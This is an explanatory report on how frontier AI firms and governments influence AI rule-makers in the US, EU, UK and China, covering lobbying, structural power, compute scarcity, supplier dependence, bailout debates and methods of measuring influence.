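# How frontier AI firms and states influence the makers of AI rules, and which regulatory tools constrain the firms

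## Who makes the rules for frontier AI, and what counts as influence over them?

Frontier AI firms develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best known. Legislatures, executives and agencies in several jurisdictions make the binding rules for these firms, and private bodies write some of the technical standards. Here, a rule-maker is anyone who writes, interprets or enforces such a rule. The firms lobby rule-makers, advise them, sell to them and occasionally sue them. It is hard to establish whether any of this changes the rules, because firms often ask for things that rule-makers already meant to do.

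### The rule-makers in December 2026

The US Congress has the widest powers, since most of the firms are American. It can pass a statute that binds every developer in the country, displace state law (preemption), set agency budgets and compel testimony. It has not yet passed a comprehensive AI law. Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Republicans hold both chambers until the new members take their seats in January. President Trump has vowed to veto Democratic bills (Boston 25 News, *Democrats win the US House and Senate*). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes, which leaves the Democrats roughly 31 and 11 short. An AI statute before 2029 therefore needs either Trump's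 signature or many Republican votes. Democrats can issue subpoenas and hold hearings without either, which is probably why they have promised so many.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would cover only developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

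The president can direct federal agencies but cannot rewrite statutes. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Secretary to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws conflict with national AI policy. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes both instructions. In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter's note *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that this order imposes nothing on private parties, and that only Congress can change the definition in the statutes.

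The White House has mostly chosen voluntary arrangements with the firms. On the day of the September order, six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and audits. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* described the accord as voluntary, with no duty to publish audit results. The signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has until about mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

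Federal agencies use existing powers, which Congress gave them mostly for other purposes. The Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips. The Defense Department chooses whose models it buys. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and in July 2026 it sought comment on a theory that existing federal law already overrides parts of state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) still listed a court ruling on that theory among the things to watch for in late November. Judges also make the rules, because they decide how far an agency's reading of a statute can go.

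State legislatures have filled much of the gap. California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed at frontier developers. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that California had enacted more AI regulations than any other state. In each state, the governor can sign or veto a bill and the attorney general can take a firm to court. Democrats gained six governorships in November, bringing their total to 30. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress.

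In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws, and the Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, amend and adopt them. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission can demand documents, test models and impose fines. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations have extra safety duties. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, noted that the legislators left many details vague so that officials could adapt them later. A firm that lost an argument in 2023 can therefore raise it again when officials draft guidance or standards bodies write technical standards.

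The UK government can introduce a bill and normally has the House of Commons majority to pass it. So far it has left AI mainly to existing regulators, each in its own sector. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the developers' cooperation but has no statutory power to stop a release.

China's ministries, led by the Cyberspace Administration, issue binding rules for particular uses such as recommendation algorithms and generative AI. Chun and colleagues described Chinese rule-making in 2024 as iterative, with companies contributing to the drafts alongside mid-level officials, academics and think tanks. Much of this happens before the public sees a text, so outsiders are less likely to find out who asked for what.

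### Influence, leverage and two kinds of power

An actor has influence when a rule-maker does something they would not have done without that actor, such as casting a vote, changing the wording of a clause, or dropping an investigation. In Colorado, for example, xAI and the US Justice Department both went to court against the state's 2024 AI Act, and legislators replaced it in May 2026 with a lighter law based on notices, before any judge had ruled. xAI influenced the law if legislators would have kept the old Act had xAI stayed out of court, but not if the Justice Department's action or their own dislike of the Act would have led them to replace it anyway.

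Lobbying is an attempt at influence and can fail. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. A year earlier, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, so the industry's campaign for a single national standard had made no progress.

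Leverage is the ability to make a rule-maker worse off by withholding or withdrawing something they need. It can exist without anyone using it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued at a December 2026 panel that inconsistent state rules could lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult. He was talking mainly about the costs to smaller businesses, and he presented withdrawal as a forecast. But a legislator whose constituents rely on such a service can take the forecast as a warning that passing a rule could mean losing the service. The amount of leverage depends on what the state would lose and how hard the service would be to replace.

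Governments have leverage over their suppliers too. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security after a dispute over contract terms. A federal judge in California found that the designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

Political scientists classify influence by its source. Instrumental power comes from deliberate political acts, such as lobbying, litigation and campaign spending. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that frontier AI firms train on, is a plausible example. Lau and colleagues report that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months to sell the company's H200 chips in China, and that in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy them. This sequence fits well with Huang having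 influenced the decision, though the administration may have had its own reasons.

Structural power comes from a firm's place in the economy. Officials who believe that growth, tax revenue or military strength depends on an industry have a motive to spare it from regulation even if no one lobbies them. Trump opened his December 2025 order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with the claim that American leadership in AI promotes national and economic security, and then moved against state laws that he thought would slow the industry. Companies had also lobbied for such a step, so the order is not a case of structural power alone, and such cases are rare. Lobbyists also use the structural argument themselves, by reminding officials how much they stand to lose. CCIA estimated in November 2025 that federal preemption would save the federal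 government about $600 billion through 2035, some $561 billion of it in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire the regulation they live under, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. They trade votes and money to politicians for things only a state can supply, such as subsidies, fixed prices and barriers against new competitors. A few companies with a great deal at stake organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little, so the companies tend to offer politicians more. On this view, a licence requirement that only the largest AI developers could afford would be a typical result of this trade.

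Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They define capture as the industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turning regulation, as written or applied, away from the public interest and towards its own. A researcher who alleges capture must then say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it because of the industry. This is harder than inferring capture from who gained, as Stigler's readers often could, but the easier method also counts a regulator as captured whenever its rule happens to suit a large company.

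A firm can get the rule it asked for without having changed the rule-maker's plans or harmed the public. Evidence from Europe suggests that firms, rule-makers and the public often have overlapping interests. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 submissions that companies, NGOs, research institutes and other groups sent to the European Commission in 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act. Every type of group expressed concern about AI and supported some mandatory requirements. A company's endorsement of regulation is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the company shaped the rules or that the public lost out.

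The same study also gives grounds for suspicion. Companies worried less about AI's downsides than the other groups did and wanted laxer rules, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. A firm can sincerely support "regulation" while trying to make a particular clause ineffective. The submissions predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what today's frontier firms want.

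### How to measure influence, and how each method misleads

In a hypothetical case, a state senator drafts a bill that would make AI developers report serious safety incidents within 24 hours. In January a firm called Calder, which opposes the bill and wants a deadline of 15 days, persuades her staff to change the deadline to 72 hours. By the end of February, 70 of the legislature's 100 members have promised to vote yes. In March a second firm, Northgate, endorses the bill, praises the 72-hour deadline and sends its lobbyists to meet members. The bill, which needs 51 votes, passes in June by 72 to 28. Northgate may have won two votes, but the bill would have passed with the same text without its support.

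One way to measure influence is to interview insiders, who know about phone calls and private threats that no document records. But insiders also have reasons to slant their accounts. The senator credits Northgate because an industry endorsement makes her look moderate. Northgate's lobbyist credits himself because he has a client to keep. A critic of the bill also credits Northgate, as proof that the senator sold out. All three accounts agree, but they are wrong, and Calder has little wish to reveal that it shaped a law it campaigned against. Interviews are also slow. Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) observed in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* that earlier interview-based research on lobbying in the Parliament covered only a few policy issues at a time.

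Another way is to compare what each actor said it wanted with what it got. Let x be the deadline a firm wants, y the deadline in the final law, and y₀ the deadline the law would have had without that firm. The distance |y − x| measures how far the firm fell short of its wish. Its influence is something else:

influence = |y₀ − x| − |y − x|

Northgate wanted a 72-hour deadline and got it, but its influence is zero because the deadline would have been 72 hours without it (y₀ = 72). Calder wanted 360 hours and got 72, but without Calder the deadline would have been 24 hours, so its influence is 336 − 288 = 48 hours. Comparing only what each firm wanted (x) with the outcome (y) therefore ranks the two firms in the wrong order. This error always arises because x and y are on the public record and y₀ is not.

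Stated wishes can also be tactical. Northgate may have preferred no bill and endorsed this one only after counting the 70 votes. A negotiator who expects to split the difference has a reason to open with an extreme demand. Chun and colleagues relay a report that the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations was a middle ground between the Parliament and the Commission, which had demanded 10^24 and 10^26. That would suggest equal influence only if both had asked for what they really wanted.

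Suresh and colleagues made this kind of comparison on a much larger scale, using language models to match position papers from 2,558 trade associations, unions and NGOs with speeches and amendments by members of the European Parliament between 2014 and 2019. No list of true links exists, so they checked their matches against retweets and published meetings. Their best method reached an AUC of 0.77, meaning it ranked a linked pair above an unlinked one about 77% of the time. They state that a match shows similar views, not that the lobby influenced the member. They also left out individual companies, which rarely publish position papers of their own. This is a serious gap for a study of frontier AI firms, because those firms often lobby in their own names.

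The third method, which political scientists call process tracing, reconstructs the decision step by step. The researcher puts drafts, letters, calendars and votes in order and tries to establish who asked for each change to the text and who else wanted it. This is the best of the three methods for the invented bill, provided that the reconstruction starts early enough. Starting in March would show Northgate's meetings followed by a comfortable majority, but would miss Calder and the change from 24 to 72, which the researcher would find by starting in January.

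Records are often too thin to establish influence. Most of what lobbyists disclose in the EU's Transparency Register is voluntary and subject to little oversight, and it is difficult to learn from it which laws or members a group has targeted. Even a clear sequence of events can mislead. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and Nvidia customer, for suspected chip smuggling. Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case went to the Justice Department. A spokesman said that Commerce had followed proper procedure. The dates alone cannot show whether the referral was routine or the result of pressure.

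Structural power is the hardest kind of power to detect through process tracing. Suppose the senator had considered requiring a licence for the largest models but dropped the idea before writing anything, because she feared that developers would leave the state. There would be no letter, meeting or earlier draft to find. In an interview, she might not mention the idea, or might remember dropping it as her own good sense. The best option would be to compare her bill with one from a state that had no AI developers to lose, but the two states would differ in other ways too.

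## How do revenue, compute and dependence give firms leverage over governments?

When a state senator drops a licensing rule because she fears that AI developers will leave, she is responding to their structural power. The political scientist Charles Lindblom described this power in *Politics and Markets* (1977) and *The Market as Prison* (1982). Companies cancel projects that a new law makes unprofitable. When enough companies do so, the economy slows and voters blame the officials in charge. Lindblom called this the "automatic punishing recoil" (quoted in Culpepper and Reinke, *Structural power and bank bailouts*, 2014).

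Frontier AI firms can benefit from this fear of a slowdown. They can also gain leverage from computing power, which few companies and countries control, and from governments' growing dependence on the firms' products.

### Revenue and the fear of a slowdown

The AI industry makes up about 3.6% of the US economy and will receive almost $1 trillion of investment in 2026, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). If the industry shrank by a quarter and nothing replaced the lost activity, national output would be about 0.9% lower. Other industries would eventually absorb some of the workers and money, but perhaps not before the next election.

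The frontier firms' own revenue is a small part of AI's effect on economic growth. Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) cites Anthropic's stock market filing, which shows revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. Much of the effect on growth comes from spending on data centres and chips, which investors finance in the hope of far larger revenue later. In November 2025 Quartz reported that OpenAI, then valued at $500 billion, had signed $1.1 trillion of agreements with chip and cloud companies. A rule can therefore alarm officials by making future revenue look less likely, even if it costs the firms little today.

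Falling share prices cause alarm faster than job losses do. In November 2026, a scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang cost the AI industry $500 billion in value, according to Townhall. Lau and colleagues report that Huang resigned and that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied it directly. Concern about the stock market might well explain Trump's lobbying, but so might a personal liking for Huang.

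Fear of an economic slowdown gives firms only limited influence over governments. The political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, quoted by Culpepper and Reinke, argued that the risk of disinvestment can rule options out but "cannot tell governments what to do". That risk may persuade an official to drop a licensing scheme, but it won't settle whether developers should report a safety incident within 24 hours or 72, so a firm that cares about the deadline still needs lobbyists.

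### The dispute over a bailout

Officials' fear of a firm's collapse helps the firm most when it is about to fail. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, endorsed a federal "backstop" that would help the company borrow, then withdrew the remark within a day. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, replied that there would be no federal bailout and that the country had at least five major frontier model companies. His reply makes sense if only one firm fails, because the others could serve its customers. But a loss of confidence could hit all of them at once because their finances are closely connected, partly through the investments that AI companies and their suppliers make in one another.

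Woll (2016) compared national bank rescues during the 2008 financial crisis and found that the financial industry did best where it was disorganised, because governments then had to stabilise the economy themselves. AI firms that compete fiercely and have no joint rescue fund could leave a government in the same position.

On 29 October 2026, House Democrats Greg Casar and Maxine Waters and 11 colleagues introduced a resolution against such a rescue. They oppose emergency lending and capital injections for insolvent AI firms and want the government to help workers and retirees instead. They also reject "exceptional regulatory support" for lenders exposed to AI, according to the draft quoted in Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself*. The resolution would not be binding even if the House adopted it. Casar wants a vote early in the new Congress, and Senator Adam Schiff planned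 to introduce a similar one in the Senate.

The sponsors' reasons for refusing a bailout are also reasons to doubt that Congress would keep refusing one. They write that AI firms owe trillions of dollars, much of it borrowed from unregulated private credit markets, and that a collapse could do at least as much damage as the 2008 crisis. If they are right, members of Congress would face enormous pressure during a collapse to approve a rescue despite a non-binding vote against it. Lenders who expect a rescue will charge less interest, and the industry will grow larger and harder to let fail. The resolution might still help a little by making a rescue embarrassing for members who had voted against one.

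OpenAI's chief executive has also offered the US government a 5% stake in the company. A Townhall commentary objected that a government with a stake in a business has a reason not to let it fail. It would also have a reason to regulate the business lightly, since strict rules would lower the value of its own shares.

Help can arrive before a collapse and under another name. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, borrow a distinction from the law professor Cheryl Block between overt bailouts, such as cash and loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as tax relief and looser rules. They put three recent measures in the covert group:

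- a bill, which the Senate has passed, that would write many of the industry's preferred energy policies into law
- the Securities and Exchange Commission's decision to spare some data centre debt from regulatory requirements
- a White House request on 12 November that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents.

The covert category is too broad to prove much about leverage. Legislators who want cheaper electricity could support the bill even if every AI company were financially sound. The liability request is stronger evidence of leverage because it came while investors were selling AI shares, but Trump had opposed strict AI rules long before then.

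### Compute, and what a country without it must ask for

Frontier models need very large numbers of specialised chips, which the industry calls compute. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier systems. Ownership is also concentrated among companies. *Infrastructural Capture* (Späth and Molinero Junior, 2025) cites figures showing that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two thirds of the cloud market.

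Some of the best-known frontier firms rent much of their compute from cloud companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reported in 2025 that OpenAI had received Microsoft's cloud services at a fraction of their cost and promised Microsoft a 20% share of its revenue. Anthropic made deals with Google and Amazon. Scarce compute therefore gives leverage mainly to the cloud companies, including some leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic.

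A country with few data centres has to ask a cloud company for capacity, a developer for access to its models, and the developer's home government for permission. That permission can disappear quickly, as allied governments learned in June 2026 when a US licensing order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski advise such countries to negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with their neighbours and run models on their own machines. They do not think most countries can train frontier models themselves, because the cost of a leading model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, if a leading model costs $1 billion today, a leading model in three years would cost $8 billion to $43 billion.

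Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. A government can therefore partly protect itself by running open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download.

This protection works better for some tasks than for others. In July 2026 British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, with closed American models on 41 recent software vulnerabilities. The best closed models achieved the most severe result, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, on about 20 of the 41, and Kimi K3 on none. On a simulated 32-step company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5. A health ministry that wants its letters summarised could probably switch to Kimi K3 without much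 loss, but a cyber defence agency that switched would find fewer of the vulnerabilities in its own systems.

Companies also sell independence to governments. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models, and compares it with the concessions that gave foreign oil companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East. It acknowledges that the oil companies came for something the host countries had, whereas AI companies present themselves as bringing the resource with them. This difference probably leaves today's buyers in a weaker position than the oil states, which eventually nationalised their wells and kept pumping. A government that seized a foreign company's data centre would own chips that go out of date within a few years, and it might lose access to the models that ran on them.

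### Dependence, with one supplier and with three

The sociologist Richard Emerson supplied a rule for working out who has power over whom. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power is a property of a relationship and that nobody simply "has" it. A buyer depends on a supplier more if it badly wants what the supplier provides, and less if it can get the same thing elsewhere at a reasonable cost. One side's power equals the other side's dependence:

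power of A over B = dependence of B on A

Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance A could overcome in B, whether or not A ever tries. B also has some power over A, so he defined A's power advantage as A's power over B minus B's power over A.

Suppose that a benefits agency uses a model from a company called Arden to process claims. The model saves the agency $100 million a year in staff costs, and the agency pays $20 million for it. No other company offers anything similar. If Arden withdrew, the agency would lose $80 million a year, so it would be better off accepting any demand that costs it less than that. Arden makes a profit of $10 million a year on the contract, which is all that it would lose. Its power advantage is $70 million. (Emerson left the exact formula for dependence open, so measuring it in dollars is a simplification.)

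Now suppose that two other companies offer equally good models for $25 million a year, and that switching to either would cost the agency a one-time $15 million. Losing Arden would cost the agency $20 million in the first year and $5 million in each later year. Arden's power advantage falls to $10 million in the first year and is negative after that, because Arden then has more to lose than the agency.

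But the agency still depends on the three companies as a group. If all three refused to work under a new audit rule, it would again lose $80 million a year. Späth and Molinero Junior make this objection to the federal government's plans to use several cloud companies, which they think spread the risk without reducing the reliance. They are right about rules that apply to the whole industry, but a second supplier protects the agency well against one company that wants a special favour. Even an industry-wide refusal might not last, because each company would be tempted to stay and take the other two's contracts.

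Emerson listed four ways to balance an unequal relationship, including finding other suppliers. The agency could also reduce its need for the model, for example by keeping enough trained staff to process urgent claims by hand. It could make its business more valuable to Arden, or buy jointly with other agencies so that Arden could not replace one lost customer with another.

### The privatization-dependency loop

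Späth and Molinero Junior, writing for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), argue that outsourcing makes governments dependent on companies, which leads to more outsourcing. In what they call the privatization-dependency loop, an agency hands a complex function to a company that performs it better. The agency's staff, data and procedures adapt to the company's systems, and switching becomes expensive. This gives the company political leverage, which it uses to shape the next round of outsourcing, and the agency hands over more functions.

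The evidence for the outsourcing is good. Federal spending on cloud services was about $17 billion in fiscal year 2024, and analysts expect it to reach $30 billion to $33 billion by 2028. One Pentagon contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle is worth up to $9 billion. Cloud companies have offered the government discounts of up to 75%, and some AI companies have offered agencies their models cheaply or for free. Späth and Molinero Junior see the low prices as a way to create dependence. That is plausible, though companies competing for a large customer would cut their prices anyway.

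The evidence on switching costs is also fairly strong. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that restrictive software licences had raised costs or reduced choice at six agencies. Some had to buy licences again to use the same software in the cloud. An agency that changes its AI supplier may also have to retrain staff, rebuild its data systems and check the new model's outputs. This would matter much more for a model that decides benefit claims than for one that drafts emails.

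It is harder to show that dependence then wins political favours. Späth and Molinero Junior's most vivid example is Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which carries NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station. In 2025 Musk attacked Trump's main budget bill, Trump threatened to cut off public money for Musk's companies, and Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that NASA relies on. Musk's leverage did not stop the bill, which Trump signed a month later. SpaceX's income from Pentagon contracts did grow, from about $200 million in 2022 to a projected $3 billion in 2025. But SpaceX also had much cheaper rockets than NASA's old Space Shuttle, and Musk had spent almost $300 million on Trump's 2024 campaign, so dependence is only one of several explanations. The Pentagon has also ordered a SpaceX satellite network that it will own and control itself, which should reduce its dependence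 on the company.

Government testers also depend on AI firms because they usually need a developer's help to study a closed model properly, whereas anyone can examine an open-weight one. In the comparison with Kimi K3, for example, the testers ran the American models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. An institute with no legal right of access, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the firms it tests. The firms benefit too, since a government test can find dangerous flaws early and reassure customers. A legal right to test, which the European Commission has, makes a tester less dependent on the firms' goodwill.

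### When a threat to leave is credible

Culpepper and Reinke studied the 2008 bank bailouts, which governments and banks had to settle within days. In October 2008 the US Treasury put $125 billion into the nine largest American banks, including healthy ones that did not want the money. Jamie Dimon of JP Morgan told his board that the deal was "asymmetrically bad" for the bank, but accepted it. The British government also wanted a common plan to strengthen the whole industry, but HSBC refused to take part, and public money went only to the weakest banks, which was a worse deal for taxpayers.

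Lobbying cannot easily explain this result, because the financial industry spends far more on politics in the United States than in Britain. Culpepper and Reinke explain it by each bank's outside option, which is what the bank could expect if it refused. HSBC earned most of its revenue outside Britain, so British regulators could do little to hurt it. JP Morgan depended on the American market, where regulators could punish it for years. Banks near collapse had no outside option in either country. The study covers a few countries in one crisis and relies partly on interviews with policymakers who may have wanted to look tough, but its logic is simple enough to apply elsewhere.

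A frontier AI firm gains by leaving a jurisdiction only if obeying a rule there would cost more than the profit it makes there. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year to obey. A firm that makes a profit of $2 billion a year in the European Union would lose money by leaving over it, but the same firm might well leave a small country where it makes $60 million. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was then under negotiation. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. One would expect this retreat if Europe was worth more to OpenAI than the Act would cost, although negotiators may still have kept the threat in mind.

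Instead of leaving a market, a firm can pressure officials more cheaply by withholding one product, or by moving its offices while it continues to sell there. If a developer moved from California to Texas, California would lose jobs and tax revenue, but the developer would still have to obey any California law that covers models sold to Californians. The threat to move is therefore most useful before such a law passes.

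Threats to leave the United States altogether are hardly credible, because most of the firms have their headquarters there and most AI chips are in American data centres. This puts the firms in roughly the same position with Washington as JP Morgan in 2008. Threats to leave are more credible in a small country that has no developer of its own, where the firms' position is closer to HSBC's in Britain.

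### What the firms need from governments

Data centres use about 4.5% of US electricity and could use between 9% and 17% by 2030, according to an industry estimate in Financial Express' *Trump’s ‘next oil’ boom targeted in new US bill*. Data centres need grid connections and building permits, so utility regulators and local officials can slow the firms down. The public would often support these regulators and officials. In an NBC News poll of 7,105 adults, 70% opposed building AI data centres in their own neighbourhoods.

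In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which is meant to stop data centres from raising households' electricity bills. The vote is weaker evidence of Congress's independence from AI firms than it looks, because the bill only requires state regulators to consider making data centres that draw more than 100 megawatts pay the full cost of supplying them. Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and three other companies had already promised in March to pay such costs.

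A proposal by Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders would hurt the firms much more. It would stop the construction of AI data centres above 20 megawatts until Congress creates a system for approving AI products. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing in the Congress that is now ending. In the next Congress, it would also have to get past Trump's veto.

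A company's leverage over a state can fall once it has invested there. Before it builds a data centre, it can ask several states to compete for it with tax breaks. Once it has spent billions of dollars on the site, it cannot move the building, and the state can ask for more. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and his main examples included mines and oil wells. AI data centres may fit the pattern less well, because owners have to replace the chips regularly and could put the new ones in another state.

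The firms also need licences to export chips and models, and some want government contracts. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a government can also punish its suppliers.

### Does the ability to restrain AI shrink with time?

Barnett argues that governments are gradually losing the ability to restrain AI. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier development, and he asks whether governments could still impose one if they decided it was necessary. Under the system he envisages, they would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and check that rival countries did the same. He identifies 15 developments that could make this harder or impossible, from chip smuggling to war between the United States and China.

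His best argument is that training methods keep improving. Estimates suggest that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips to train today, then after three years at the slow rate, an equally capable one could be trained in the same time with about 3,700, which inspectors could probably still find. At the fast rate, a single chip would be enough. The range is too wide to say when monitoring would stop working, but it gets harder every year at either rate, and governments cannot make researchers forget a method. A country also cannot easily prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

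Barnett makes a weaker case that the firms' political power will close the window. He expects them to grow richer and lobby against restraint, but he classes their influence as reversible and society's dependence on AI as difficult but not impossible to reverse. Growth can also make firms less popular. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in the November elections said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

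Dependence on today's AI products would also give firms little leverage against the plan Barnett describes. Governments would ban new training runs above the limit but let people keep using existing models. The benefits agency would keep its claims system and the resulting gain of $80 million a year. Investors would lose far more, because they have paid for data centres expecting better models. Officials considering the plan would have more reason to fear a stock market crash than the loss of a supplier.

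Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and he concludes that governments should act early. This follows only if acting early does little harm. Some of his proposals would probably do little harm, such as requiring developers to report what their models can do. But he also suggests that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent from large cloud companies, so that the chips stay in a few places where inspectors can find them. This would make training easier to monitor, but it would also make small buyers more dependent on Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

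## How do firms use lobbying, expertise and campaign money?

Structural power cannot determine the wording of a law, so a firm that wants a particular clause has to reach the people who write it. It can send lobbyists, supply technical information, hire officials, lend staff to government, fund research, argue its case in public, and spend money on elections. Researchers know a fair amount about which of these channels AI firms use, but much less about what the firms get from them.

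### Which channels do firms use most?

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues put this question to AI policy experts in 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked at American think tanks, universities and advocacy groups, and two were current or former congressional staffers. The team did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In each 40- to 60-minute interview, the interviewer showed the expert a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered most at the time. The table gives the number of interviews in which each channel came up.

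| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding technical information or selecting it | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to engineers and famous executives | 7 |
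| Media capture | Shaping press coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying bodies that write standards | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

The counts measure how many experts worried about a channel. They cannot show that agenda-setting changes more laws than donations do, since only one or two people might know about a donation that swung a decisive vote. The figure for donations is also out of date, because the AI industry's super PACs did not exist when the experts gave their views. In early 2024, one expert thought donations were unimportant but expected them to grow.

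Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules or no rules. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, the behavior Stigler's theory predicts.

News coverage gives a different ranking. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts the conduct of AI companies and sympathetic governments into 27 "mechanisms" of capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that the team's experts had built up while discussing capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between late 2023 and early 2025, around international AI summits and the EU's negotiations over the AI Act.

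The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection and 3% of the Reuters stories. Officials moving to or from industry appeared in 24% of the experts' articles and 5% of the Reuters stories. The labels were also hard to apply. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements to reach a final set.

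The 27 mechanisms include sponsoring events and ignoring copyright law, and a company can do either without changing any rule. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to quantify how much capture occurs. Wei's interviews don't quantify it either, because neither study could compare a law with what it would have been without the companies' influence.

### Direct lobbying

A lobbyist tells a legislator or her staff what a clause would cost, proposes other wording, and finds out which members might be persuaded. Getting a meeting is usually easy. One expert told Wei and colleagues that elected officials think they have to see lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub.

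Trade associations are influential because their positions look like the view of a whole industry, even if the largest members had most of the say. The same expert called the appearance of industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence". Wei and colleagues also cite press reports that many companies support AI regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

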